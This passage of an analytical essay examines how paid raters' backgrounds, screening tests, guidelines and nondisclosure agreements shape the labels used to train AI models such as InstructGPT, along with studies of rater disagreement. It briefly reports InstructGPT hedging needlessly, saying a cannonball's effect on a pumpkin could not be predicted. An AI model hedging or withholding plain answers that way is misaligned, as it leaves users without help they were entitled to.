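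Nineteen of the labelers answered a voluntary survey. The published percentages fit four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans, one person from each of seven other countries, and one person who skipped the question. Zimbabwe was the only African country represented. About three quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. The published results don't cover religion or politics, either of which could affect how someone judges an insult. OpenAI's labelers for an earlier project on summarizing text were more likely to be White and American, according to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020).

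To get the job, candidates had to judge much as OpenAI's researchers did. They marked which texts were sensitive, meaning likely to arouse strong negative feelings, and ranked several answers to the same request. The researchers looked for about 75 percent agreement with their own decisions on each task, though they didn't apply the cutoff rigidly. They also asked candidates for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. OpenAI couldn't legally hire by demographic group, and the researchers hoped this question would give the team a broad range of knowledge. But the agreement test worked against that aim, because it penalized candidates for recognizing insults the researchers had missed.

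The labelers agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time. A second group from the same vendors, who hadn't taken the screening test, agreed 77.3 percent of the time, so choosing people who judged like the researchers didn't increase agreement among the labelers. On the summarization project, the researchers had agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time. Assuming 50 percent agreement by chance on a choice between two answers, 72.6 percent corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45. Röttger and colleagues' annotators reached a kappa of 0.78 with detailed rules, though on a simpler task. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that Anthropic, another AI developer, got only 63 percent agreement from its early annotators.

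Few of these disagreements would have been visible in InstructGPT's training data, because OpenAI had only one person label most comparisons to save money. That person ranked four to nine answers to a request at once. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, so one contractor's view of a single request could enter the data as 36 comparisons.

### The researchers' share and the labelers' share

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged their own influence, writing that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study." They wrote the instructions and answered labelers' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. But they listed themselves second among the groups whose preferences the model reflects, after the labelers and before the customers who wrote most of the prompts. OpenAI had taken most of those customers from a waiting list that began with its own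 employees.

The researchers' influence is easiest to see in one of InstructGPT's faults, unnecessary hedging. When a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged partly because they had told labelers to reward humility about what the model knows. The labelers themselves may have found such answers irritating.

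OpenAI also told labelers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness while producing the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A labeler who followed these instructions would have had reason to prefer the joke about coast people during training and the refusal to tell it during the evaluation, even if her own view of coast people stayed the same.

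At first, labelers also recorded whether an answer was "potentially harmful". The researchers dropped this question because labelers had to speculate too much about how people would use the answer. They replaced it with narrower questions that left less room for a labeler's own view of harm, such as whether the answer was inappropriate for a customer assistant or denigrated a "protected class", a term from American discrimination law.

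The labelers' own influence is harder to detect. In one experiment, the researchers divided the labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4 percent of the choices made by labelers they had learned from and 69.6 percent of those made by the group left out, so overall it made little difference which labelers supplied the data. But only about 1 percent of the prompts used to train the reward model asked for a moral judgment, and 7 percent had sensitive content, so the labelers could have disagreed about every moral question without changing the average much.

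### From a vote to a reward

A reward model gives each answer a number. The gap between two answers' numbers represents how likely a rater is to prefer one to the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the rewards for answers A and B, and exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Equal rewards give a probability of 50 percent, and a higher reward for A means that raters usually prefer A.

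Let A be the joke about coast people and B the refusal. Suppose raters in group X prefer the joke 90 percent of the time, while raters in group Y, many of whom grew up on the coast, prefer it 20 percent of the time. If group X supplies 60 percent of the labels, the joke wins 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 62 percent of the comparisons. Solving the formula for the gap gives ln(0.62 / 0.38) = +0.49.

| Who supplies the labels | Share preferring the joke | Reward gap (joke minus refusal) |
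|---|---|---|
| 60% group X, 40% group Y | 62% | +0.49 |
| 20% group X, 80% group Y | 34% | −0.66 |
| Any mix, under a strictly enforced guideline | 10% | −2.20 |

The refusal wins when group X's share falls below about 43 percent, which could happen if a platform shut out workers from X's region, as Remotasks did in Africa.

The last row shows what happens if the guideline forbids regional stereotypes and reviewers enforce it so strictly that both groups choose the joke only 10 percent of the time. The mix of raters no longer matters, and the labels carry the values of whoever wrote the guideline. Those values may still be close to group Y's. If the writer had consulted people from the coast, raters in group X would be passing on a view they don't hold.

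Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues, in *Nothing Comes Without Its World* (2024), discuss a criticism known as the "tyranny of the crowd worker": that annotators or the people who write their guidelines decide which principles a model follows, so it serves the preferences of a minority. The phrase lumps together two groups with very different amounts of power. Crowd workers decide the result in the first two rows of the table, but they decide nothing in the third, so the phrase doesn't fit them there.

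The reward model's scores also can't show whether raters disagreed with one another or were each undecided. The gap would still be +0.49 if every rater, from the coast or not, chose the joke 62 percent of the time.

Training can then turn a modest majority into near unanimity, because developers adjust the language model to earn high rewards rather than to match the split in the labels. They do penalize it for moving too far from its starting point, with a weight of 0.02 for InstructGPT. If nothing else restrained the model, the highest-scoring version would multiply its original odds of giving the joke rather than the refusal by exp(0.49 / 0.02), or roughly 40 billion. Real training stops far short of that, but the calculation shows how a model could end up telling the joke almost every time even though 38 percent of the labels favored the refusal.

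### What a rater's judgment is for

Whether that outcome is a fault depends on why the developer consulted raters. Coyne distinguishes three possible reasons, which he calls extension, evidence and authority.

Under extension, raters stand in for the system's designers, who don't have time to judge every answer. A good rater gives the label the designer would have given. Gold labels are the right way to check her work, and the designer can overrule her freely. If group Y's raters dislike a joke that the designer finds harmless, their labels are errors.

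When ratings are used as evidence, raters tell the designer something the designer doesn't know. If the designer wants to know whether the joke is harmful, people from the coast may be the best witnesses. To learn what a community thinks of the joke, the designer should ask a fair sample of that community and keep the 62 to 38 split, because a majority vote would throw away the information the designer wanted. Checking these raters against the designer's own answers would defeat the purpose of asking them.

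Raters have authority when their decision counts because of who they are, whether or not it is correct. Coyne compares such a group to a "mini-legislature". He thinks it would need to be a random or representative selection of the public, and that the developer would probably have to agree to be bound by its decisions. A lone annotator has no such authority. The workers at Sama and the 40 people who labeled data for InstructGPT also lacked it under these conditions, because a vendor or client selected them for other reasons and could remove them.

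Coyne classifies InstructGPT as "extension", citing the researchers' remark about their own preferences and the screening for agreement. He classifies Anthropic's early work as "evidence". Its researchers mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, and didn't reject people for disagreeing. This may partly explain why Anthropic's agreement rate was lower than OpenAI's. If so, the lower rate isn't a sign of worse work.

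His example of authority is "jury learning", a 2022 method that models each annotator separately and lets a developer choose which groups decide a label, and in what proportions. I find this example less convincing, because a developer who can choose the jury after learning how each member tends to vote has kept most of the authority.

Some of these roles are incompatible. A company can't claim that its raters speak for the public while dismissing those who disagree with its designers. Coyne warns that a company could use such a claim to shift responsibility for harmful answers onto raters it controls. He sees this as a risk in how companies describe their methods and doesn't accuse any particular developer of doing it deliberately.

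He also argues that vague instructions leave raters to choose their own role. InstructGPT's labelers had to ensure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which could mean by company policy, the community's standards or the rater's own. Yet all 19 people who answered OpenAI's survey agreed that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do, much as Ali, in Sofia, thought everything was clear. This doesn't necessarily contradict the argument about vague instructions, because each labeler may have been confident in a different interpretation.

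The full instructions were more specific than that phrase. In borderline cases, labelers had to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help them. They were giving a personal preference, but as imagined customers, and a rater who normally enjoys cruel jokes might not want one from a help desk. Their judgments resemble the guesses annotators in Buenos Aires made about what their client would value, except that here the client had told labelers whom to imagine.

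The fieldwork also suggests that developers will have trouble learning what workers themselves think about moral questions. Workers whose pay depends on matching an expected answer will probably try to give that answer, however the client words the question. A client that wants to know what people in Nairobi find hateful would have to stop scoring their answers against an expected one.

### When raters contradict themselves

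All three roles rest on the assumption that a rater has a judgment to give, which Ghafouri and colleagues dispute. Their most important result comes from PluriHarms, a dataset in which people scored how harmful requests to an AI system were, from 0 to 100. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6 percent of requests.

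Inconsistent raters were more lenient. The more consistent half of raters scored requests about 13 points higher for harm than the other half did. If inconsistent raters were only adding random noise, their errors should have fallen about equally on both sides. Removing these raters makes a dataset stricter, so a company that does this as routine cleaning is also making a moral choice, perhaps without realizing it.

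The stricter labels aren't obviously better. A rater who gives a high score to every request that mentions a reactor will be very consistent, while one who tries to work out what each user wants may score similar requests differently. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or discounting inconsistent raters produces a better reward model.

They also tested whether demographic, ideological, psychological or behavioral traits predicted inconsistency, but these explained little or none of it. A company therefore couldn't avoid the problem by hiring from a different country or age group. It is also less likely that removing inconsistent raters would exclude one particular group's views, though it would still reduce the influence of lenient people.

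Consistency checks miss another kind of disagreement, in which raters interpret the question differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Even if each applies her own meaning consistently, their labels will still conflict. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the remedy would then be to ask a clearer question. It would be a mistake to treat the conflict as a difference in values and build a separate model for each rater's taste.

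### Did African raters give ChatGPT the word "delve"?

Raters might also pass on habits that no guideline mentions. Vocabulary is convenient to study because words are much easier to count than values. ChatGPT became notorious for overusing "delve", and in 2024 the journalist Alex Hern suggested in the Guardian that outsourced African workers were the source, since the word is supposedly more common in Nigerian English.

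Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, found that "delves" rose from 0.21 to 14.38 occurrences per million words in biomedical abstracts between 2020 and 2024. They identified 21 words that had risen in this way and that ChatGPT overused. When they looked for these words in collections of English from different countries, they found no evidence that any national variety used them especially often. This is only weak evidence against Hern's suggestion, because most of the collections held only about a million words, in which a word as rare as "delve" might appear once or not at all.

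They also asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without such words. The overall result was inconclusive, though participants tended to reject abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they already associated it with AI. A study of Indian participants also couldn't show whether Nigerians like the word.

For a second study, Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, recruited 400 people, 90 percent from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia. They first compared two versions of Meta's Llama model, only one of which had been trained on human preferences, and listed the words this version used more often, such as "nuanced" and "underscore". Participants then chose between pairs of abstracts, one with many of the listed words and one with few. Nearly half the participants failed checks for attention or speed. The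 remaining 213 preferred the abstract with more of the words 52.4 percent of the time.

In the reward formula, 52.4 percent corresponds to a reward gap of only 0.10. With InstructGPT's penalty, even that gap would multiply the odds of the wordier answer more than a hundredfold at the theoretical limit. This supports Juzek and Ward's explanation of how a preference too slight for any rater to notice could become an obvious habit in a model.

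The study is much weaker evidence about Africa. It had no comparison group of Americans or Europeans, who might have liked the same words just as much. It also didn't test "delve", because the researchers had removed every abstract containing it or any of the other 20 notorious words. They leave open whether the preference comes from raters' dialect, their age or the task itself. Raters from anywhere may take scholarly words as a sign of quality when they have to skim an unfamiliar text.

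Scale AI closed Remotasks in Nigeria between Meta's releases of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, which made a more direct test possible. *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models* (Chooi, 2026) compared two-word phrases in each model's writing, before and after the training that turns a language model into an assistant, with those in collections of Nigerian and American English. This training moved Llama 2 toward Nigerian English and Llama 3.1 slightly away from it. The trained Llama 2 also avoided contractions such as "it's", in keeping with the formal English that Nigerian schools encourage.

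This is better evidence that raters can affect a model's style, but it depends on Meta having used Scale AI's Nigerian workers for Llama 2. Chooi considers that highly likely but has no direct record of it. Meta may also have changed other parts of the training between the two models. The Nigerian collection was entirely written, but the phrases most typical of the American collection included "do you" and "i was", which sound like conversation. Some of the apparent difference between countries may therefore be a difference between speech and writing.

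The figures for "delve" don't support Hern's suggestion. In samples of roughly 220,000 to 260,000 phrases, the number containing the word rose after training from one to seven for Llama 2 and from two to twelve for Llama 3.1. Llama 3.1, which presumably had no Nigerian raters, used the word more, though Chooi rightly considers the numbers too small to support a conclusion.

Even a clear Nigerian influence on a model's style wouldn't show that the model had absorbed Nigerian moral views. Raters may have written some of the sample answers, as InstructGPT's labelers did, and the model would learn their phrasing directly. Few clients check whether a rater prefers "it is" to "it's", but many check her hate speech labels. People in different countries give different moral ratings when researchers ask for their own views, but a company's quality assurance may remove those differences before the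 labels reach a model.

### What has replaced the paid rater

Companies now also collect preferences from users. Once ChatGPT opened to the public, its users could rate answers, and by January 2024 they could do so in 193 countries. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes this as a significant improvement in the diversity of the people giving feedback. It at least widens who can take part, but the users who rate answers may not resemble those who don't. A user who asked for a cruel joke will also probably mark down a refusal, whatever the joke's targets would think.

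Developers can also have a language model compare the answers in place of a human rater, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. In one version, constitutional AI, people write a list of principles (the constitution), and the model applies them. Coyne reports that AI feedback is much cheaper than human feedback and that initial studies found it worked about as well or better on benchmarks.

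By 2026, AI feedback had replaced only part of the human work. Coyne calls it a major new trend but still describes RLHF as the dominant method. Ghafouri and colleagues write that AI judges increasingly replace human evaluators, but that human preferences remain central to evaluation, personalization and safety training. Neither paper estimates what share of preference labels still comes from people, and developers disclose too little for others to estimate it.

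A constitution makes some of the designers' values easier to see. In Coyne's terms, writing the principles is a form of extension, because the designers are setting out their own judgments. He contrasts this with ordinary RLHF, in which an instruction such as "avoid harmfulness" conveys little of what the designers want. The difference is smaller in practice, since InstructGPT's labelers had several paragraphs on how to weigh harm against helpfulness.

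Principles still need interpreting. Suppose one principle in a constitution is to prefer the answer that is less demeaning to people because of where they come from. This makes clear that regional insults count, which the classifiers' guidelines often leave unclear. But the rating model still has to judge whether "too lazy even to steal properly" is demeaning or a feeble joke. It relies on patterns in the text it learned language from, and Coyne notes that these may reflect independent moral thinking, community standards or a mixture. If people from the coast wrote little of that text, their view of the joke will have little influence. Earlier raters may also have some influence, because developers have often trained the rating model on human preferences too.

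Replacing human raters with AI also removes people who might question a rule. The Sama employee who couldn't classify a story about rape asked OpenAI's researchers what to do. An AI rater will return a label unless someone has designed it to flag doubtful cases.

Coyne describes two variations that bring other people back in. In collective constitutional AI, an outside group, perhaps chosen to be representative, decides on the principles, and the model extends that group's judgments instead of the designers'. The group comes closer to having real authority than most raters do, but it would have that authority only if the developer accepted principles it disliked.

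In inverse constitutional AI, a language model infers principles that would explain people's preference labels. This could reveal values that nobody had written down, but not whose values they were. If the method were applied to InstructGPT's labels, the resulting constitution might well include a rule favoring hedging, which the labelers rewarded because OpenAI had told them to.

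## Studies that ask raters for their own moral judgment

InstructGPT's labels don't show whether the labelers themselves liked hedging. Several research teams have instead asked raters for their own opinions, mostly without scoring the answers against expected ones. The results give some idea of how much raters would disagree if guidelines and quality assurance didn't push them toward the same answer.

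### Offensiveness in 21 countries

In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2024), Davani, Díaz and colleagues asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to each rate 40 online comments in English on a five-point scale. The researchers chose half the comments because earlier annotators had tended to disagree about them, and another 40 percent because they mentioned gender, sexual orientation or religion. Half the participants received a definition of extremely offensive language, which covered profanity and very rude words that insult a particular person or group. The rest relied on their own understanding.

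Participants then answered a 36-item questionnaire from moral foundations theory, which holds that people everywhere share a few moral concerns but weigh them differently. The questionnaire scored each person from 1 to 5 on care (not harming others), equality, proportionality (rewarding people by merit), loyalty, authority and purity. Purity means avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination, so it is closest to the Manila moderator's talk of sin.

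People in the Arab countries gave the highest average rating, 1.19, followed by Latin Americans at 1.13. The lowest average was 0.80, both in Oceania and in a group made up of China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam. The gap of 0.39 is too large to be chance, but modest. Ratings within these regions had standard deviations of about 1.2 to 1.5, so ratings from different regions overlapped heavily. The differences between regions remained when the researchers took age, gender or social status into account, and giving people a definition reduced them only slightly.

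Ratings varied far more between individuals than between countries or regions. In the study's statistical model, individual differences accounted for 39.5 percent of the variation in ratings, country for 2.9 percent and region for 0.7 percent. Knowing that a rater is Egyptian or Australian therefore reveals little about how she will rate a comment.

Davani and colleagues conclude that moral values matter far more than geography, but their figures don't support so strong a claim. The 39.5 percent covers every stable difference between raters, including a habit of choosing high numbers, and the moral questionnaire explains only some of these differences. Someone who scored one point above her country's average on care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive, and for purity the difference was 0.05. Two raters from the same country who were three points apart on purity would therefore differ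 by 0.15, less than half the gap between the Arab countries and Oceania.

The researchers also tested whether a country's average care score mattered. That estimate was larger, at 0.27, but with only 21 countries it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Of the six concerns, only care and purity helped explain the differences between regions. So the study gives some evidence that local moral sense affects labels, but a worker's country is a poor guide to that moral sense. Neither Kenya nor the Philippines was among the 21 countries.

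The researchers also compared the ratings with scores from Perspective API, a Google program that websites use to detect toxic comments. Its scores were closest to the majority ratings in Latin America and the Arab countries, and furthest from those in Oceania and the East Asian group. Davani and colleagues suggest that this may be because so many crowdworkers live in poorer countries. If they are right, some American websites are applying the standards of annotators abroad. But they didn't trace the program's training labels to particular workers.

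Participants gave their own opinions on 40 comments in a median time of 13 minutes, or 19.5 seconds per comment. Indian moderators who review 1,500 posts in a shift have almost exactly the same time for each post. Some of the differences between participants may therefore come from hurried reading.

### Fact-checkers who helped write the labels

AI4Dignity (2021–22), a project led by the anthropologist Sahana Udupa of the University of Munich, gave raters a say in the labels themselves. It worked with 13 independent fact-checkers: four each in Germany and India, three in Brazil and two in Kenya. Some were immigrants, gay or transgender people, or members of the castes and ethnic groups that online abusers target. They chose and labeled hateful posts from the social media they followed, for €1.50 each. *Listening to Affected Communities to Define Extreme Speech* (Maronikolakis, Wisiorek and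 colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting dataset of 20,297 passages.

*Ethical scaling for content moderation* (Udupa, Maronikolakis and Wisiorek, 2023) describes a scheme with three labels for speech. Derogatory speech is uncivil but can usually stay online. Exclusionary speech calls for or implies excluding a vulnerable group, and dangerous speech has a reasonable chance of triggering harm such as violence or deportation. Under the scheme, platforms should usually remove the last two. The fact-checkers wanted finer distinctions, but the computer scientists preferred a short list because a model would learn it more easily.

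The fact-checkers had more influence over the list of groups that a post could target. Those in Brazil asked the researchers to add women, because online misogyny was severe there. The German fact-checkers pointed out that refugees were missing, and that Germans welcome some immigrants but deride refugees.

The two Kenyans disagreed about whether the Kikuyu and Kalenjin, two large ethnic groups that held political power, were ethnic minorities. One said they were because politics often sets them against everyone else, while the other said they were too large and powerful to count. Since exclusionary speech has to target a vulnerable group, the answer could decide whether a post should be removed. The researchers and fact-checkers agreed to add a category called "large ethnic groups" and reviewed the affected passages. The new category became the most common target in the Kenyan data.

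Similar questions came up in India. In the state of Kerala, right-wing supporters are a minority, and members of the communist party often attack them online. A fact-checker quoted in the Shorenstein Center's *Ethical Scaling* (2022) asked whether these attacks therefore counted as exclusionary speech against a minority. Others objected to a rule that attacks on politicians could only be labeled derogatory, because an insult to a Muslim politician may be aimed at Muslims in general. The researchers advised them to label such posts as exclusionary. The researchers still settled some questions of interpretation, as a client would, but they also changed the categories when fact-checkers objected.

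Taking part in these discussions didn't lead the fact-checkers to agree. A second fact-checker from the same country labeled about half the passages without seeing the first label:

| | Same severity label | Agreement beyond chance on severity (alpha) | Agreement beyond chance on target (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 86% | 0.12 | 0.62 |
| Germany | 68% | 0.35 | 0.79 |
| India | 40% | 0.04 | 0.81 |
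| Kenya | 58% | 0.21 | 0.50 |

Alpha uses the same scale as kappa. Brazil's alpha is low despite 86 percent agreement because 93 percent of its passages were derogatory, so two people could often agree just by choosing the most common label. In India, fact-checkers nearly always agreed on whom a post attacked, but their agreement on how serious the attack was barely exceeded chance. Kenya had the least agreement on targets, which fits the dispute over the Kikuyu and Kalenjin.

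Agreement was lowest for dangerous speech, at 19 percent across the four countries. The fact-checkers may have disagreed because they had different information, not different values. The project defines a post as dangerous only if the speaker has great influence over an audience with fears to exploit. The person who found the post may have known who wrote it and where, but the second fact-checker saw only the text and had to guess.

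### What a model learned from these labels

Maronikolakis and colleagues trained several language models on the labels. They call the results F1 scores, but a program that always answered "derogatory" scored 100 for that label and 0 for the others, so each score works like the share of passages with a given label that the program got right. On the Kenyan data, a multilingual model got about 85 percent of derogatory passages right, 48 percent of exclusionary ones and roughly half of the dangerous ones. The second Kenyan fact-checker matched the first on 69 percent of derogatory passages, 11 percent of exclusionary ones and 57 percent of dangerous ones.

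The model therefore predicted the exclusionary label much better than a colleague from the same country did, but probably not because it understood exclusion better. Each fact-checker collected posts from particular accounts and groups, so the model could have learned which words tended to go with which label in those posts. The researchers found that its decisions relied heavily on insults and the names of groups, such as "luo" and "kikuyu". Its performance was also erratic. In India, it recognized 46 percent of exclusionary passages in one set of test data and 4 percent in another.

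Models did badly on posts from countries they had not been trained on. The multilingual model trained on Brazilian posts labeled everything from the other three countries derogatory. Language was only part of the problem. When the researchers used only English passages, a model trained on Indian posts identified none of the dangerous ones from Kenya, while a model trained on Kenyan posts identified between 55 and 75 percent, depending on the test data.

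The transfer tests are good evidence that labeling hate speech takes local knowledge, but they can't show whether local values differ, since fact-checkers never labeled posts from one another's countries. A model whose training data didn't include the word "Kalenjin" would fail on Kenyan posts even if Indians and Kenyans had the same idea of danger.

Local knowledge helped the fact-checkers find posts that Perspective API missed. Udupa and colleagues ran nearly 18,000 of the passages through the tool. In one Indian post, the writer told a minority "We are 80%, you are 18%" and asked it to imagine what would happen if the majority hit back. Perspective API scored the post 0.09 out of 1 for toxicity, presumably because it contains no abusive words. English posts from Kenya that fact-checkers had labeled exclusionary averaged 0.14 for severe toxicity, compared with 0.57 for exclusionary posts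 in German. The dataset contains no harmless posts, however, so this test can't measure how often a platform using the fact-checkers' standards would remove innocent posts.

### Asking raters where a judgment comes from

The fact-checkers could argue about categories, but their labels didn't record their reasons. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) asked 30 crowdworkers to give reasons for their labels. The paper calls a label a "situated annotation" when it comes with an account of how the rater's background influenced it.

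Participants first noted their ethnicity, gender and any disability, and how these had affected their lives. They then rated the fairness of two short advertisements, one for a secretarial job and one for a luxury skin product. After each rating they highlighted the passages that mattered, tagged them with parts of their identity, such as class or native language, and explained the connection. Five participants later gave hour-long interviews.

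The explanations showed differences that ratings alone would have missed. The skin advertisement promised "the flawless fairness you truly deserve". One Black woman said the line made her feel good because she was unhappy with her skin, while a white woman took it to mean that she wasn't pretty enough for society. Another Black woman objected that the advertisement treated darker skin as inferior. Some explanations were harder to use. One woman wrote mainly about people who couldn't afford luxury products but tagged her comment "gender".

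Some participants reconsidered their judgments when they reflected on them. A woman who had rated the job advertisement "very fair" noticed that its demand for native English speakers could exclude bilingual people who spoke the language perfectly. But the researchers collected ratings before the reflection and didn't ask for new ones afterward, so a dataset of ratings alone would still list the advertisement as "very fair". Arzberger and colleagues describe such changes of mind without counting them, and they had no comparison group that rated the texts without reflecting, so their study doesn't show how often reflection changes a label.

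The explanations also need some caution, because participants had just spent several minutes thinking about ethnicity, gender and disability and would naturally look for reasons of that kind. People in Wu's experiment gave reasons for choices they hadn't made. A rater who immediately objects to an advertisement might sincerely attribute her reaction to being a woman when it came more from a dislike of advertising.

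Participants spent an average of 32 minutes on the reflection process, and one took 67. At the study's rate of £9 an hour, two ratings cost about £4.80. Labeling a dataset the size of HateXplain this way, with three workers for each of 20,148 posts, would take about 16,000 hours and cost roughly £145,000 in wages. This estimate is probably too high, because workers would need the introductory exercises only once, but even a quarter of the time would mean four minutes per label.

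The method also upset some participants. One man found it painful to remember his childhood, and a white woman felt guilty about her advantages. Some participants wrote almost nothing, in one case only the word "Women". The researchers interpret these answers as a decision to hold back, though boredom or confusion could explain them equally well. They suggest reserving the method for high-stakes or morally complex cases. The Sama employee who asked about the rape story had such a case, and a box for her reasons would have been more useful there than on posts that everyone found obscene.

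### Why companies usually treat disagreement as noise

For *Annotator Diversity in Data Practices*, Kapania and Taylor (2023) surveyed 44 people who build AI systems and conducted 16 interviews. Many knew that annotators' backgrounds matter and described the issue with some subtlety, but they rarely took it into account when planning a dataset. *A hunt for the Snark* (Wang, 2023), a summary by another member of the research team, reports that these practitioners usually chose annotators by language or location and seldom considered experience.

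Some of the reasons were practical. A vendor recruited the annotators, and the people ordering the labels often knew nothing about them and couldn't talk to them. Deadlines were short, and a more varied workforce cost more. The law can also be an obstacle, and *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024) quotes one dataset curator who said that some personal attributes "might even be illegal to ask about in a particular country." OpenAI had faced a similar obstacle when it hired InstructGPT's labelers.

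Other reasons were practitioners' beliefs about labels. Many believed that their tasks had definite answers and that training could make annotators objective. When annotators disagreed, practitioners looked for a fault in the guideline, the task or the annotator. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) cites this research as a sign that awareness of annotator diversity is growing. That reading is generous, because the practitioners' awareness rarely affected what they did.

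*The Consensus Trap*, which reviews 346 papers and shares two authors with this research, calls the underlying mistake the "noisy sensor" fallacy. The fallacy is to treat annotators like thermometers that all measure the same temperature with small random errors. The usual remedy, majority voting, works well when the errors really are random. If three annotators each independently mislabel 10 percent of posts, and there are only two labels, the majority will be wrong on 2.8 percent.

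Adding annotators has a different effect when people hold different views. Suppose 40 percent of possible annotators consider the insult about coast people hateful and 60 percent don't. A majority of three annotators chosen at random will call it hateful 35 percent of the time, so the label depends largely on who happened to be working. With 101 annotators, that drops to about 2 percent. The label is much more reliable, but only because the view held by 40 percent of people almost never enters the dataset. A client that sees only the higher reliability will think the data has improved.

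### Some disagreement is plain error

Critics of majority voting can go too far in preserving disagreement. Annotators misread posts, click the wrong button and answer at random to finish sooner, and treating all of these errors as diversity makes a dataset worse. In one of Juzek and Ward's studies, nearly half the participants failed checks for attention or speed. Ghafouri and colleagues found that some raters also contradict themselves, and there is little point in preserving a view that a rater doesn't hold consistently.

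*The Consensus Trap* argues that ground truth is an illusion, but it also cites a finding that people with lived experience of a subject were 1.9 times as accurate as paid crowdworkers. Accuracy can only be measured against a right answer, so the two claims are compatible only if some questions have right answers and others don't. Whether "Mulley" is an insulting word for Muslims in India is a question of fact, and an annotator who doesn't know the word will get it wrong. The severity of the insult depends more on values.

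The majority may also make errors of this kind. The review describes a Chicago project in which student annotators saw less aggression in tweets from vulnerable communities than members of those communities did. If the students missed threats because they didn't know the local slang, a majority vote among them would have kept the mistake. In that case, cleaning the dataset by removing annotators who disagreed with the majority would remove the people who understood the posts.

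Clients can separate some errors from differences in values at little expense. They can show a rater the same post a week later to check whether her view is steady, and ask for a one-sentence explanation, which can reveal a misreading. Discussion can show that the question was unclear, as it did when the Kenyan fact-checkers argued over the word "minority". The review cites a conflict zone where disagreement about hate speech reached 71 percent, and argues that only discussion among local experts could resolve it. Sama's calibration sessions on Tigray give reason to doubt that it would, because even moderators who knew the region well left some disputes unresolved.

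### What this says about raters who must pass a test

None of these studies reproduced the conditions of paid annotation. The fact-checkers were professionals whose opinions the researchers had sought, and Arzberger and colleagues told participants to rely on intuition. Davani and colleagues came closest to ordinary quality control by mixing in five comments that they considered undeniably inoffensive and removing anyone who failed on them. This test was much easier to pass than one that required matching gold labels on disputed posts, and a person who chose "not offensive at all" every time would have passed it.

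A stricter test could change which opinions a client hears. Suppose applicants must give the client's answer on four of five questions, the threshold that *NormViz* used. Careful applicants from one group agree with the client 90 percent of the time, and equally careful applicants from another group agree 70 percent of the time. About 92 percent of the first group will pass, but only 53 percent of the second. If equal numbers apply, the first group will make up 63 percent of the workforce before labeling begins. The client may believe the test removed careless people, even though every applicant in this example was careful.

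Workers who pass still have to keep their scores up. *The Consensus Trap* describes workers in poorer countries who set aside their own views and guess what the requester wants because they fear losing their pay. Annotators in Buenos Aires similarly guessed what their client would value. That pressure could easily erase the modest differences that Davani and colleagues measured between countries. Participants in that study who received a definition still differed by region, but nobody corrected them for departing from it. Large differences in paid workers' labels therefore seem unlikely where checks are strict, and more likely where a client asks for opinions and checks only for attention.

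Dropping the checks on whether raters agree doesn't by itself bring in a wide range of views. Anthropic didn't reject its early crowdworkers for disagreeing, but *Decoding Alignment* (2025) reports that they all lived in the United States, that 68 percent were white, and that Anthropic had selected many of them for how much work they produced.

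## What nondisclosure agreements and vendor secrecy keep out of view

Outsiders know who Anthropic's early crowdworkers were because Anthropic chose to publish this. To trace whose values a particular label reflects, a researcher would also need the guideline in force at the time, the worker's first answer, any correction, and the name of the product trained on the result. The client has the guideline and knows the product, the vendor may have the corrections, and only the worker can remember her reasons; their contracts usually keep this information separate.

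### What workers may not say

Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan in Colombia who works for five labeling platforms, told AFP in 2025 that one employer had failed to pay her about $900 for three months' work. Rojas reports in *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain* that Fuentes couldn't name the company because she had signed a nondisclosure agreement. The company therefore didn't have to answer her accusation, and other workers couldn't learn from her which company to avoid.

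Riesewieck told Fortmann that vendors in Manila offered moderation jobs as work for data analysts. Recruits learned what the job was only when training started. They had code words for Facebook and couldn't tell even their families what they did. Michael Geoffrey Asia, who wrote romantic messages under false identities in Nairobi, couldn't tell his wife about his work.

Nondisclosure agreements may affect workers' judgments as well as hide them. If a worker's sense of right and wrong comes partly from her family and church, a ban on discussing the job keeps her from asking them about a troubling rule, as she normally would. She can still ask her team leader, who will probably tell her what the client wants.

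Secrecy can also limit workers' careers. In *Ghostcrafting AI*, Rahman and Sultana (2025) found that clients and platforms barred freelancers in Bangladesh from showing finished work in their portfolios, and sometimes threatened legal action against those who claimed authorship.

Pidoux and colleagues surveyed African data workers, 63 of whom answered a question about the challenges of their jobs. Of these, 42 listed strict confidentiality agreements and 52 listed fear of reprisal for speaking up, so at least 31 listed both. Relaxing the agreements would therefore still leave many workers afraid to speak up. Most of the survey's 81 respondents were unemployed, and people who had lost their jobs may remember their employers as more threatening than they were, but the most frightened current workers probably didn't respond.

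Raters for leading chat assistants have reason to be careful about speaking out too. In September 2025, GlobalLogic, a subcontractor that helps train Google's Gemini, fired almost 250 people in the United States after several had complained about pay and working conditions. "They just want docile annotators," Andrew Lauzon, one of those fired, told Rojas. GlobalLogic declined to comment. The timing alone doesn't prove retaliation, but it might be enough to keep the remaining raters quiet.

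### What researchers had to leave out

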